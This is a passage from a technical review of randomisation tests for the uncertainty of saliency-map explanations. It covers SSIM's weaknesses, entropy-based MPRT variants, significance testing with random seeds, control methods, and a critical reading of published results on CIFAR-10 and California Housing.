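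De Jong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a pretrained ensemble on CIFAR-10. The correlation between label noise and epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.31 to above 0.9. A combination may therefore pass the shuffled-label test after fine-tuning and fail it when trained from scratch, or the reverse. The tester should retrain the networks the same way as the networks people will use, including any pretraining and frozen layers.

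## How to score a run

Either test produces two uncertainty maps for each input, one from the trained networks and one from the randomised or shuffled-label networks. When comparing them, it helps to check separately whether the map changed, whether uncertainty rose, and whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. The map can change completely without uncertainty rising, and a small rise might have been a fall with another random seed.

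Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compared the standard deviations directly for the housing data. For photographs they used SSIM, which can only show whether the map changed.

### What SSIM measures

SSIM compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. Take the same patch from two uncertainty maps. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the average values in the patch, $v$ and $v'$ the variances across its pixels, and $\mathrm{cov}$ the covariance between the two patches. Then

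$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2mm' + C_1}{m^2 + m'^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov} + C_2}{v + v' + C_2}.$$

The first factor compares average levels and the second compares patterns. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Most software sets them to $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values.

Swapping the two maps leaves the formula unchanged, so SSIM contains no information about which map has the higher uncertainty. If every standard deviation in a patch is multiplied by $k$ and the constants are negligible, SSIM equals

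$$\left(\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right)^2.$$

SSIM is 0.64 whether uncertainty doubles or halves across the whole map, and about 0.04 whether it rises or falls tenfold. In one of Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's examples, which combines Integrated Gradients with dropout, the standard deviation map becomes almost blank as they randomise more layers, and they counted the falling SSIM as a pass.

Rescaling each uncertainty map first can cause the opposite mistake, because it hides an overall rise in uncertainty. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing single maps by their root mean square. If every value in an uncertainty map doubles, this rescaling gives the same map as before, so SSIM is 1.

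Without rescaling, the choice of $L$ matters. If the standard deviations are around 0.001 and the software assumes a range of 1, the constants dominate both factors, and almost any two maps get an SSIM close to 1. It is safer to set $L$ from the trained networks' uncertainty maps and keep it fixed.

### One invented example, three verdicts

The numbers in this example are invented. A trained combination has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at four pixels. Their average is 0.25 and the average size of the mean map is 1, so the coefficient of variation is 0.25. The table shows four possible results of randomising the weights. An SSIM below 0.5 counts as a pass, and so does any rise in the average standard deviation or the coefficient.

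| What happens | New standard deviations | Average size of mean map | SSIM | Average standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maps fade | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04, pass | 0.025, fail | 2.5, pass |
| The maps get stronger | 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48 | 2 | 0.97, fail | 0.30, pass | 0.15, fail |
| Uncertainty moves to other pixels | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | −1, pass | 0.25, fail | 0.25, fail |
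| The networks disagree more | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23, pass | 0.50, pass | 1.0, pass |

(SSIM treats the four pixels as one patch, with both constants set to zero. The coefficient is the average standard deviation divided by the average size of the mean map.)

Only the last result passes on all three measures. On SSIM, the other two runs in which the average standard deviation didn't rise also pass, but the run in which it rose by a fifth fails. SSIM is useful for describing how the pattern of uncertainty changed, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a combination passes.

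### Noise gets a very low SSIM

Binder and colleagues prove that a map of pure noise does extremely well when a low SSIM counts as success. Fix the average values of the two patches and suppose that their covariance isn't negative. SSIM is then closest to zero when the covariance is exactly zero. Because $2mm'$ can't exceed $m^2 + m'^2$, the first factor is at most 1, so the smallest achievable size of SSIM is no more than

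$$\frac{C_2}{v + v' + C_2}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a variance of 0.01 in each patch, this is about 0.04. Independent random numbers have zero covariance, so they reach this level without depending on a network.

Other common measures have the same weakness. Noise reduces the rank correlation to zero. Among maps with non-negative covariance, it also maximises the mean squared difference between two rescaled maps, and that maximum is 2 when the scores average zero. Binder and colleagues found that gradient and Integrated Gradients maps came close to 2. They take this as a possible sign of noise, because the gradients of ReLU networks are known to vary almost randomly between pixels.

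Uncertainty maps have an extra source of noise, since each standard deviation is an estimate from a limited number of maps. Suppose the true standard deviations in a patch average 0.1 and vary between pixels with a standard deviation of 0.02. With five networks, each estimate has an error of about 35%, or 0.035. If the errors are independent between pixels and the constants are negligible, two separately trained ensembles will have an SSIM of only

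$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.035^2} \approx 0.25,$$

even though nothing has been randomised. With 50 networks in each ensemble, the figure is about 0.8. A low SSIM after randomisation therefore means little unless the tester knows what SSIM two trained ensembles would have.

### Two repairs for single maps

Hedström and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of noise on the 2018 weight test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Their Smooth MPRT adds a little random noise to many copies of the input, averages their saliency maps, and then computes SSIM. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using seven saliency methods and input-first order. The results changed a lot as the number of copies increased to about 50, but little after that.

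Smoothing raised the SSIM of the gradient-based methods considerably, so part of their good scores came from noise. Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. The largest gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise doesn't seem to explain most of the differences between methods.

Smoothing each network's map before computing the standard deviation would reduce noise, but it would also remove some of the disagreement between networks that explanation uncertainty is meant to measure. If users will see unsmoothed maps, the score would not describe the uncertainty in the maps they see.

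Their Efficient MPRT drops similarity altogether. It sorts the scores of one saliency map into 100 bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of pixels in bin $j$. With $e$ for the trained network's map and $\hat e$ for the map after full randomisation, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A positive value means the map became more complex. Hedström and colleagues expect this from a faithful method, because the randomised network's output has higher entropy. The calculation needs only two maps per input.

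They applied it to ten saliency methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and added a control that assigns every pixel a random number. No method was best in every setting, and the rankings differed strongly from those of the original test. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. The random control ranked lower than under the original test, as it should. In some settings, however, GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below the random control by small margins.

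Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests. A reliable test should give stable results after minor changes to the inputs or weights, and different results after disruptive ones. One of the two new versions had the highest reliability in all 16 comparisons. However, the scores for all three versions were between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale up to 1, and many differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

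Efficient MPRT sounds like a test of rising uncertainty, but its entropy describes how varied the scores are within one map, not how much the networks disagree. Three invented pairs of maps show the difference:

| Maps of two networks | Entropy of each map | Average standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.56 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.25 |
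| (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9) | 1.39 | 0 |

The maps in the second row highlight different pixels, but they are as simple as those in the first row. The maps in the third row are complex but identical across networks. Computing the entropy of the uncertainty map doesn't solve the problem either, because if the bins span each map's own range, doubling every standard deviation leaves the entropy unchanged.

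### Comparing random networks with each other

A difference between a trained and a randomised network may arise only because any two networks differ. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *GNN-VIEW*, which tested saliency maps for a weather-forecasting network. They randomised all the network's weights with five seeds, then measured the correlation between the trained network's maps and each random network's maps, and between the maps of the random networks.

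For a forecast during Hurricane Laura, the random networks' Integrated Gradients maps always resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's maps. The result was similar for 50 randomly chosen forecasts and for 50 with especially large errors. The random networks' maps therefore have something in common, presumably because the networks share an architecture and inputs, and training changes it. If the random networks' maps had resembled each other as little as they resembled the trained network's, the low correlation with the trained network would have shown nothing about training.

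SSIM between uncertainty maps is worth computing for three kinds of pairs: two trained ensembles, a trained and a random ensemble, and two random ensembles. In the earlier example with five networks per ensemble, an SSIM of 0.2 between a trained and a random ensemble would not be evidence of change, because two trained ensembles score only about 0.25. Training a second ensemble takes more compute than drawing random weights, but with MC dropout a second set of masks takes almost no extra compute and at least shows how much of the difference comes from sampling.

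Lucatelli and colleagues also compared the maps with the input itself. This is especially useful for Integrated Gradients, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ can keep SSIM high even if everything else has changed. They avoided rank correlation for their maps because many near-zero scores would have inflated it.

### Measuring the rise

Some images have much higher explanation uncertainty than others, so the tester should compare each image's uncertainty before and after randomisation. Suppose the average standard deviations for three images are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 before randomisation and 0.15, 0.55 and 0.95 after it. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but uncertainty rose by 0.05 for every image.

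For input $i$, let $S_i$ be the average standard deviation over all features in the trained networks, and $S_{i,r}$ the same quantity after full randomisation with seed $r$. With $n$ inputs, the average paired difference on a logarithmic scale is

$$D_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{S_{i,r}}{S_i}.$$

On this scale, a doubling for one image and a halving for another cancel out. A $D_r$ of 0.69 corresponds to a typical doubling. If any $S_{i,r}$ is zero, the logarithm is undefined, and the tester should look for a seed error or a network that passes no signal.

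The result is one number per seed, however many images there are, because all images in a run share the same random weights. Suppose $D_r$ varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the individual differences vary just as much between images within one run. A tester who uses one seed and counts 1,000 images as 1,000 independent results will calculate a standard error of about 0.01. The real standard error is about 0.3, and more images won't reduce it, but using ten seeds will reduce it to about 0.1.

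Lucatelli and colleagues used the forecast as the unit in their significance tests, pairing the results for each of the 50 forecasts. This supports conclusions about other forecasts by the same networks, but not about results with new random weights.

A trend statistic can summarise the intermediate stages. Kendall's tau is a simple choice. It is the number of pairs of stages in which uncertainty rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. The ensemble in the earlier four-weight chain had uncertainties of 0.52, 1.1, 0.38, 0.13 and 0.06. Uncertainty rises in only one of the ten pairs, so tau is −0.8, even though the first step doubled the uncertainty.

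But tau is low for a curve that jumps once and then stays flat. The values 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 have a tau of only 0.4, although uncertainty tripled and stayed high. Tau is therefore better as a description than as a condition for passing. The tester should compute it separately for each seed, because the stages of one run share random weights and so aren't independent.

### Is the rise larger than chance?

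*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found relevant brain activity. The paper proposes testing explanations of a trained network against those from randomised networks. If $b$ of $B$ random draws give a result at least as extreme as the trained network's, the p-value is

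$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were another random draw, each of the $B + 1$ results would be equally likely to be the most extreme. With 19 random draws, the trained network would be the most extreme by chance one time in twenty, so the lowest possible $p$ is 0.05. With fewer draws, the lowest possible $p$ is higher.

For explanation uncertainty, an extreme result is an unusually low one, so $b$ is the number of seeds for which $D_r$ is zero or negative. For $p$ to reach 0.05, all seeds must show a rise if there are 19, while up to four can show no rise if there are 99. The ten repetitions suggested earlier for the weight test are enough to see whether the result is stable, but the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, about 0.09.

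If the trained ensemble is no different from the random ones, the chance of ten rises out of ten is 1/11. It would be 1/1,024, the same as for ten heads in a row, if the ten differences were independent, but they all use the same trained ensemble. If that ensemble happens to have low uncertainty, all ten differences will be positive together.

In the shuffled-label test, 19 permutations with ensembles of ten take 200 training runs, including the ten on true labels. The earlier budget of 60 runs covered five permutations, for which $p$ can't fall below 1/6. With ensembles of three, the same 60 runs would cover 19 permutations. Each standard deviation would be much rougher, but the p-value would remain valid, provided the ensemble trained on true labels also has three members.

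The more combinations are tested, the more likely it is that some pass by chance. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's summary contains 20 verdicts, so at a threshold of 0.05 we would expect about one false pass if none of the effects were real. The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0025, which requires at least 399 random draws per test. That many draws are feasible for random weights, but usually not for retraining on shuffled labels.

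### Choosing the null hypothesis

How meaningful a p-value is depends on its null hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment that trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did far better than guessing on every layer, but on no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT.

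In the shuffled-label test, the natural null hypothesis is that the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference to average explanation uncertainty. Under this hypothesis, the true order of the labels is one of many equivalent orders, as the p-value formula assumes. The formula also requires the same training procedure for every order, which is another reason for the control with equal numbers of epochs.

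The weight test is less straightforward because the two runs recommended earlier test different hypotheses. With new weights drawn from the initialisation distribution, the null hypothesis is that the trained network is indistinguishable from an untrained one, which can be false just because training changed the size of the weights. With shuffled weights, the null hypothesis is that the arrangement of the trained weights doesn't matter, which is closer to what the test is meant to check.

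Shuffling the pixels of an uncertainty map would be a poor null model. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, explains that shuffling values across the grid destroys their smoothness, so every smooth quantity passes the test easily, whatever the network learned. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the results from 95% of them. For example, a linear model recovered one term of an equation from a trained network's last hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95% of the comparison networks stayed below 0.08.

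### A pass rule

The following rule covers both tests:

1. Before the run, choose the inputs, the number of seeds or permutations, and the smallest rise that would matter in practice.
2. Compute $D_r$ for each seed from the average standard deviation, using fully randomised or shuffled-label networks.
3. Require a p-value of 0.05 or less, corrected for the number of combinations tested.
4. Require the median $D_r$ to reach the chosen minimum.
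5. Repeat the calculation with the coefficient of variation, and report both results along with the average size of the mean maps.

A minimum rise is needed because even a tiny rise can be consistent. A rise of 20%, or a $D_r$ of 0.18, seems a sensible default for the weight test. This may be too strict for shuffled labels when the original labels are hard to predict. In the earlier regression example, with an $R^2$ of 0.1, the rise was only 5% under an ideal method.

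If the standard deviation and the coefficient disagree, it is better to report a mixed result than to choose the more favourable measure afterwards.

### Controls

A scoring procedure should also give the right answer for methods whose behaviour is known in advance. The edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues compared with saliency maps is the obvious one to start with. It produces the same map for every network, so its standard deviation is zero before and after randomisation, and it should fail. If it passes, the code has an error. The program may be using different inputs for different networks.

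A tester can check the measure with a map of random numbers, like the one Hedström and colleagues included. Suppose each network's map consists of fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is about 0.29 whether or not the network is trained, so this control should fail too. But with ten networks and $L = 1$, the SSIM between the two uncertainty maps is only about 0.2, so a tester who relies on SSIM would pass the control.

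The most troublesome control is a method designed to pass. Let $e(x)$ be an edge map, $p_t$ the probability that network $t$ gives to its favourite class, and $z_t$ a fresh set of standard normal random numbers, one per pixel. Define the saliency map as

$$E_t(x) = e(x) + (1 - p_t)\,z_t.$$

The map gets noisier as the network becomes less confident. If the trained networks have a confidence of 0.95, the standard deviation is about 0.05 at every pixel. If randomisation reduces their confidence to 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 0.9, an 18-fold increase in uncertainty. The coefficient of variation rises too, because the average map is still roughly the edge map.

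| Control | SSIM | Standard deviation before and after | Correct verdict | Verdict from a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 1 | 0 and 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Random numbers | About 0.2 | 0.29 and 0.29 | Fail | Fail |
| Edge map plus noise that depends on confidence | Near 0 | 0.05 and 0.9 | Fail | Pass |

This last method contains no information about which features the network uses, yet it would still pass with more seeds or a stricter p-value threshold. For real combinations, the tester can also record each network's confidence and look separately at the inputs where confidence barely changed. If explanation uncertainty rises only where confidence falls, the saliency maps may add nothing to what the predictions already show.

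## What the published experiments found

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) ran both tests on photographs and on house prices, and 11 of the 20 results were passes. On house prices, only ensembles passed both tests with both saliency methods. On photographs, every combination passed, but any change in the uncertainty map counted as a pass, and one combination passed because its map faded until it was almost blank.

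### Photographs

The experiment on photographs used a small convolutional network with MC dropout, trained on CIFAR-10, and made maps with Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. SSIM scores compared the maps before and after randomisation, separately for the mean map and the uncertainty map.

In the weight test, both kinds of map became less similar to the originals as more weights became random. The SSIM of Guided Backpropagation's mean map fell to about 0.1. Guided Backpropagation had failed the weight test in the 2018 work, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes that failure as the work's most-discussed finding. But the 2018 cascade started at the output, while this one started at the input, where Hedström and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation responds to the weights.

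The SSIM of the uncertainty maps fell less than that of the mean maps. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye nevertheless concluded that both combinations pass.

The published experiments show one photograph in detail for each saliency method. With Guided Backpropagation, the mean map and the uncertainty map both get noisier as more layers become random, but with Integrated Gradients, both go almost blank. The colour scale of the Integrated Gradients uncertainty map runs from 0 to 0.05 at every stage, so the fading shows that the standard deviation fell.

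That result is a fail by the two authors' stated expectation, at least for this photograph. It's hard to tell whether the same happened across the dataset, because the only dataset-wide figures are SSIM values, which don't distinguish a rise from a fall.

The label test has the same problem. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the earlier SSIM formula and are not published values. They give the uniform change in all standard deviations that would produce the reported SSIM if the formula's constants were negligible.

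| Saliency method | SSIM of mean map | SSIM of uncertainty map | Uniform rise giving that SSIM | Uniform fall giving that SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 | 40% | 29% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 | 138% | 58% |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye compare these values with a theoretical maximum of 1 and count both combinations as passes. But two networks trained on the true labels wouldn't reach 1 either, and their SSIM might be 0.894 or lower.

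The gap between the two saliency methods may also be partly a matter of scale. In the photograph that illustrates the label test, the colour scale for the standard deviation ends at 0.05 for Integrated Gradients and at 0.25 for Guided Backpropagation. Suppose the software assumed a range of 1, so that $C_2 = 0.0009$, and take two uncertainty maps with the same average level but completely unrelated patterns. If the values in a patch vary between pixels with a standard deviation of 0.01, then

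$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{0.0009}{0.01^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.0009} \approx 0.82.$$

If the values vary five times as much, the result is about 0.15. Integrated Gradients could therefore have kept a high SSIM even if shuffling the labels had thoroughly rearranged its uncertainty.

### House prices

The California Housing dataset has about 20,000 rows, one per district, with eight features such as location, median income and number of rooms. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye trained a network with three hidden layers of eight units and a single output. They tested eight combinations, pairing each of dropout, DropConnect, Flipout and ensembles with both Guided Backpropagation and LIME. This time they compared the standard deviations directly, so the criterion matches the stated expectation.

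Their verdicts for both datasets were as follows (a dash marks a pair they didn't test):

| Dataset and uncertainty method | Guided Backpropagation, weights | Guided Backpropagation, labels | Integrated Gradients, weights | Integrated Gradients, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Housing, dropout | Pass | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass |
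| Housing, DropConnect | Fail | Fail | – | – | Fail | Fail |
| Housing, Flipout | Fail | Fail | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| Housing, ensembles | Pass | Pass | – | – | Pass | Pass |

On the housing data, the 8 combinations of uncertainty method and explanation method passed 7 of 16 tests. Only two combinations passed both tests, ensembles with Guided Backpropagation and ensembles with LIME. The LIME combination passed only on a lenient reading, because its uncertainty rose and then stayed constant, while the authors expected it to keep rising.

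The two tests disagree about three of the eight combinations. Dropout, for example, passes the weight test only with Guided Backpropagation and the label test only with LIME. Three combinations pass the weight test, four pass the label test, and two pass both. If the passes were distributed at random, two or more combinations would pass both tests half the time. The housing results therefore give little reason to think that the two tests detect the same property.

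### Claims that go beyond the table

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested ten of the 24 possible combinations of two datasets, four uncertainty methods and three saliency methods. Some of their conclusions extend to the 14 they did not test.

In the abstract, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye write that ensembles seem to pass both tests consistently with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and LIME. However, the table has no result for ensembles with Integrated Gradients, which they tested only with dropout on CIFAR-10. They repeat the claim, which may be a mistake, in the abstract of the version for a 2024 workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision.

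Randomisation tests of ensembles with Integrated Gradients wouldn't have been hard to run, since Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro combined the two methods on CIFAR-10 in their companion paper. However, they studied only trained networks there and ran no randomisation tests.

The preprint's conclusion contains another overstatement, that dropout and ensembles "always pass our tests" with any of the three saliency methods. On the housing data, dropout failed two of its four tests. Earlier, the paper more accurately reports that only ensembles consistently pass the weight test, and that dropout and Flipout only sometimes pass the label test.

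The companion paper's advice is also hard to reconcile with the table. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude there that any uncertainty method combined with Guided Backpropagation can produce useful and highly confident explanations, based on its cleaner maps and lower standard deviations. On the housing data, Guided Backpropagation failed at least one randomisation test with three of the four uncertainty methods, and both tests with DropConnect and Flipout. Low uncertainty in a trained network is weak evidence for a combination if the uncertainty stays low, or falls, when the network has lost what it learned.

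Even the claim that Guided Backpropagation has lower uncertainty than Integrated Gradients seems to depend on how the maps are drawn. In the companion paper's picture of a truck, Guided Backpropagation has the fainter uncertainty map, but in the test paper, its colour scale for the standard deviation goes three to five times higher than that of Integrated Gradients. The reversal could be due to the different photographs or to different rescaling of the maps.

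### Why the housing comparison is uneven

Ensembles had an advantage on the housing data because all 225 of the network's parameters differ between members, while the other uncertainty methods covered only the nine parameters in the last layer. The other methods' curves can fall just because the random layers below shrink the gradients, as in the earlier example of the four-weight chain. The table therefore doesn't show how dropout, DropConnect or Flipout would perform if they covered the whole network.

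The label test has a different weakness. The authors describe the network trained on shuffled prices as overfitted, meaning it fits its training data but does not generalise. This is doubtful for such a small network. A linear regression with 225 coefficients would on average explain only about 1% of the variance of 20,000 shuffled prices. A neural network of the same size might do somewhat better but is very unlikely to memorise them, so the output of the network in the experiment was probably close to constant.

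If so, the ensembles passed without memorising anything, and their extra disagreement must have another source. With Guided Backpropagation, one candidate is the rule that deletes negative signals. Take a network with two identical hidden units, both active, whose output is the first minus the second:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.$$

The gradient is zero, as it should be for a constant output. Guided Backpropagation keeps the signal of $+1$ to the first unit and deletes the signal of $-1$ to the second, so it gives $x$ a score of 1. Ensemble members whose hidden units cancel in different ways could then have very different maps even though they all predict roughly the average price. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why ensembles also passed with LIME, which depends only on the outputs.

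The housing charts also appear inconsistent for Flipout with Guided Backpropagation. Both tests start from a network trained on the true labels, so the weight test's standard deviation at zero randomised layers should be about the same as the label test's for true labels. The weight-test chart reaches 1.75, and because Flipout's uncertainty fell as layers became random, this maximum should be the trained network's value. The label-test chart reaches only 0.007, 250 times lower.

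Dropout with LIME looks similar. Its charts reach 0.40 in the weight test and 0.0012 in the label test. If the trained network had started the weight test near 0.001, reaching 0.40 would have been a roughly 400-fold rise, yet the combination failed that test.

The two tests may have used different inputs, differently scaled maps or separately trained networks, so the size of the uncertainty can't be compared between them. These differences don't affect whether the uncertainty rises or falls within one test, so the verdicts could still be right. Comparing methods is also risky, because dropout's chart for Guided Backpropagation reaches more than twice as high as the ensembles' chart in the weight test, but less than a hundredth as high in the label test.

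### What the experiments were for

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye say they aimed mainly to show that the tests are valid and effective. Ranking the methods was secondary, although they call dropout and ensembles the best uncertainty methods. They think the mixed results show that the tests are useful. Some uncertainty methods pass with one saliency method and fail with another, which suggests to them that the two interact and need to be tested together.

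The experiments do support that narrower point. Testing dropout only with LIME would have produced the opposite verdicts from testing it only with Guided Backpropagation. The tests' validity is harder to establish because that requires combinations whose quality is known beforehand, such as the edge detector and random-number controls described earlier. Without them, mixed verdicts could come from either a good test or an erratic one.

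The authors acknowledge that they tested only a small selection of methods and datasets. They note that there could be other ways to compare explanation uncertainty besides SSIM and directly comparing standard deviations, and they think the comparison has to suit the use case and the type of input. They also warn that explanation uncertainty can itself mislead, and that there is no guarantee that the prediction, its uncertainty or the explanation is correct.

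### Replications and later use

No independent replication of the 2024 experiments appears to have been published. Software such as Xplique includes the 2018 weight test for single maps. In the companion paper, presented at a 2025 workshop, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro still evaluated their combinations with the coefficient of variation and with pixel insertion and deletion tests, according to the abstract.

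The closest later experiment is in *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't cite the 2024 tests. The paper explains which pixels matter to a network's internal representation of an image, rather than to its score for a class. To check the uncertainty of these explanations, it applies Hedström and colleagues' Efficient MPRT to uncertainty maps. Efficient MPRT measures the relative increase in a map's entropy after full randomisation.

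They compared five methods on 1,000 images from each of two photograph collections. For the gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, they made ten copies of each image with random parts of the input set to zero, and took the standard deviation of the ten maps. RELAX, an earlier method from the same group, covers parts of the image with random masks and measures how much the representation changes. REPEAT, their new method, runs RELAX ten times and records how consistently each pixel counts as important. The results for the Pascal VOC collection were:

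| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| REPEAT | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| RELAX | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Gradient | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.23 | −0.10 |

The results for the other collection, MS-COCO, were almost the same. Only REPEAT had a positive score, so only REPEAT passed.

These failures don't contradict the 2024 results, in which Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients passed. Wickstrøm and colleagues kept the network fixed, so their standard deviations come from altered inputs or random masks and don't include disagreement between networks. Their score also measures how varied an uncertainty map is, not how high its values are. A score of −0.16 means the map's entropy fell by 16%, which could happen even if the standard deviation rose at every pixel.

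REPEAT also measures a different kind of uncertainty, which is about whether a pixel is important rather than about its exact score. Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that if the threshold for importance is 2, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important, even though its score varies. They therefore estimate the probability $p$ that a pixel is important and use $p(1-p)$ as its uncertainty. This is zero when all runs agree and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly.

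In REPEAT's formula, however, each run's vote also depends on the pixel's score as a share of the highest score in the map. If a pixel is above the threshold in all ten runs but always has half the highest score, its $p$ is 0.5 and its uncertainty is 0.25, the maximum, even though the runs agree perfectly. REPEAT's uncertainty map therefore partly reflects how strong the scores are, and its positive results may partly reflect how randomisation changes that strength.

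## What a pass or a fail shows

The best argument for the randomisation tests is that they don't require a correct map for comparison. The weight test also takes little enough computation to run on every new combination.

Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example for single maps. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the saliency map stayed the same, the map never explained how scans relate to diagnoses. The same reasoning applies to the uncertainty of an explanation. If a software fault left random values in one layer of a hospital's network and the uncertainty stayed the same, a doctor couldn't use it to detect the fault.

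This argument only requires the uncertainty to change. A fall would also distinguish the two networks, although it would mislead a doctor who takes low uncertainty as reassurance. Requiring a rise also assumes that uncertainty should be low for correct explanations and high for wrong ones.

### Correct maps of useless networks

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of saliency maps across random networks doesn't measure how well each map describes its network. A network with random weights still has a definite gradient. For example, two randomly drawn linear models might be $f(x) = 0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$ and $f(x) = -0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2$. Their gradient maps, $(0.3, -0.7)$ and $(-0.5, 0.2)$, describe them perfectly, yet the standard deviations across the two maps are 0.4 and 0.45. An edge detector describes neither model, but its standard deviation is zero.

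A saliency explanation can be uncertain in two ways. The first is uncertainty about what this particular network does, which includes LIME's explainer noise but doesn't affect an exactly computed gradient. The second is uncertainty about which network the data support. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) cites work showing that equally accurate models may support different explanations.

Suppose a table of houses gives the floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet. After rescaling, the two columns are identical, so the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ make the same predictions but have different saliency maps, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. We know exactly what each model does, but we can't use the data to choose between them.

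Both randomisation tests address uncertainty about which network the data support. The weight test uses a fully random ensemble to measure how much the maps vary before training, and so shows whether training reduced that variation. The label test trains networks on data whose features do not predict the labels, and compares their spread with that of networks trained on the real data.

Uncertainty about what one network does need not rise in either test. Slack and colleagues' intervals for LIME, for example, should be just as valid for a random network as for a trained one. A method that measures only this kind of uncertainty could therefore fail both tests even if it measures it correctly.

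Even an ideal method for the other kind can pass one test and fail another. The earlier Bayesian regression with a known noise variance fails the label test. But it passes the weight test if that test replaces the trained distribution with the prior and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, because the weight's standard deviation then rises from 0.02 (with 1,000 examples) to 1.

There is some evidence for a weaker form of the premise. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, on tabular data, epistemic uncertainty correlates strongly with the stability of explanations (how little they change under small disturbances) and their faithfulness (how well they match the model's behaviour). The paper uses this uncertainty in place of slower checks of explanation quality. But it measures the uncertainty of predictions, not the spread of saliency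 maps, and a relationship that holds for a working model needn't hold after randomisation has destroyed that model. Binder and colleagues similarly object that the 2018 weight test produces an implausible network, and that it isn't clear which practical property of a well-trained network the test measures.

It is easier to defend the weaker premise that explanation uncertainty should be smaller when the data better determine which network is right. Under this premise, a rise in uncertainty in the weight test is a good sign, but a flat result in the label test may not be a fault.

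### What to run next

A pass or a fail can have several causes, and one more run can distinguish most of them. In this table, a false pass is a rise that doesn't come from lost learning, and a false fail is the absence of a rise that doesn't count against the combination.

| Outcome | Possible cause | Reading | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Training had brought the networks' maps together | Real pass | The rise should survive the runs in the next four rows |
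| Rise | The new weights are larger, or memorising made the gradients steeper | False pass | Shuffle the trained weights instead; in the label test, compare the coefficient of variation |
| Rise | Each ensemble member got its own random weights | False pass | Randomise one layer, with the same draw for every member |
| Rise | The saliency method adds noise | False pass | Repeat the map on each fixed network, and look at inputs where confidence barely changed |
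| Rise | Only the trained network's probabilities were saturated | False pass | Explain logits |
| Flat | The uncertainty doesn't depend on what the network learned | Real fail | Compare single maps before and after; if they haven't changed either, suspect the saliency method |
| Flat | Skip connections kept the network working | False fail | Check accuracy and randomise more layers |
| Flat | The method is close to an exact posterior (label test) | False fail | Train on a quarter of the data; $\sigma$ should roughly double |
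| Flat | Explainer noise hides the change | False fail | Use more altered copies and separate the two variances |
| Fall | Small weights or inactive units made the maps blank | False fail | Shuffle the trained weights and measure the batch-normalisation statistics again |
| Fall | Only one layer is stochastic | False fail | Retrain with dropout or random weights in every layer |
| Fall | The randomised network's probabilities are saturated | False fail | Explain logits |
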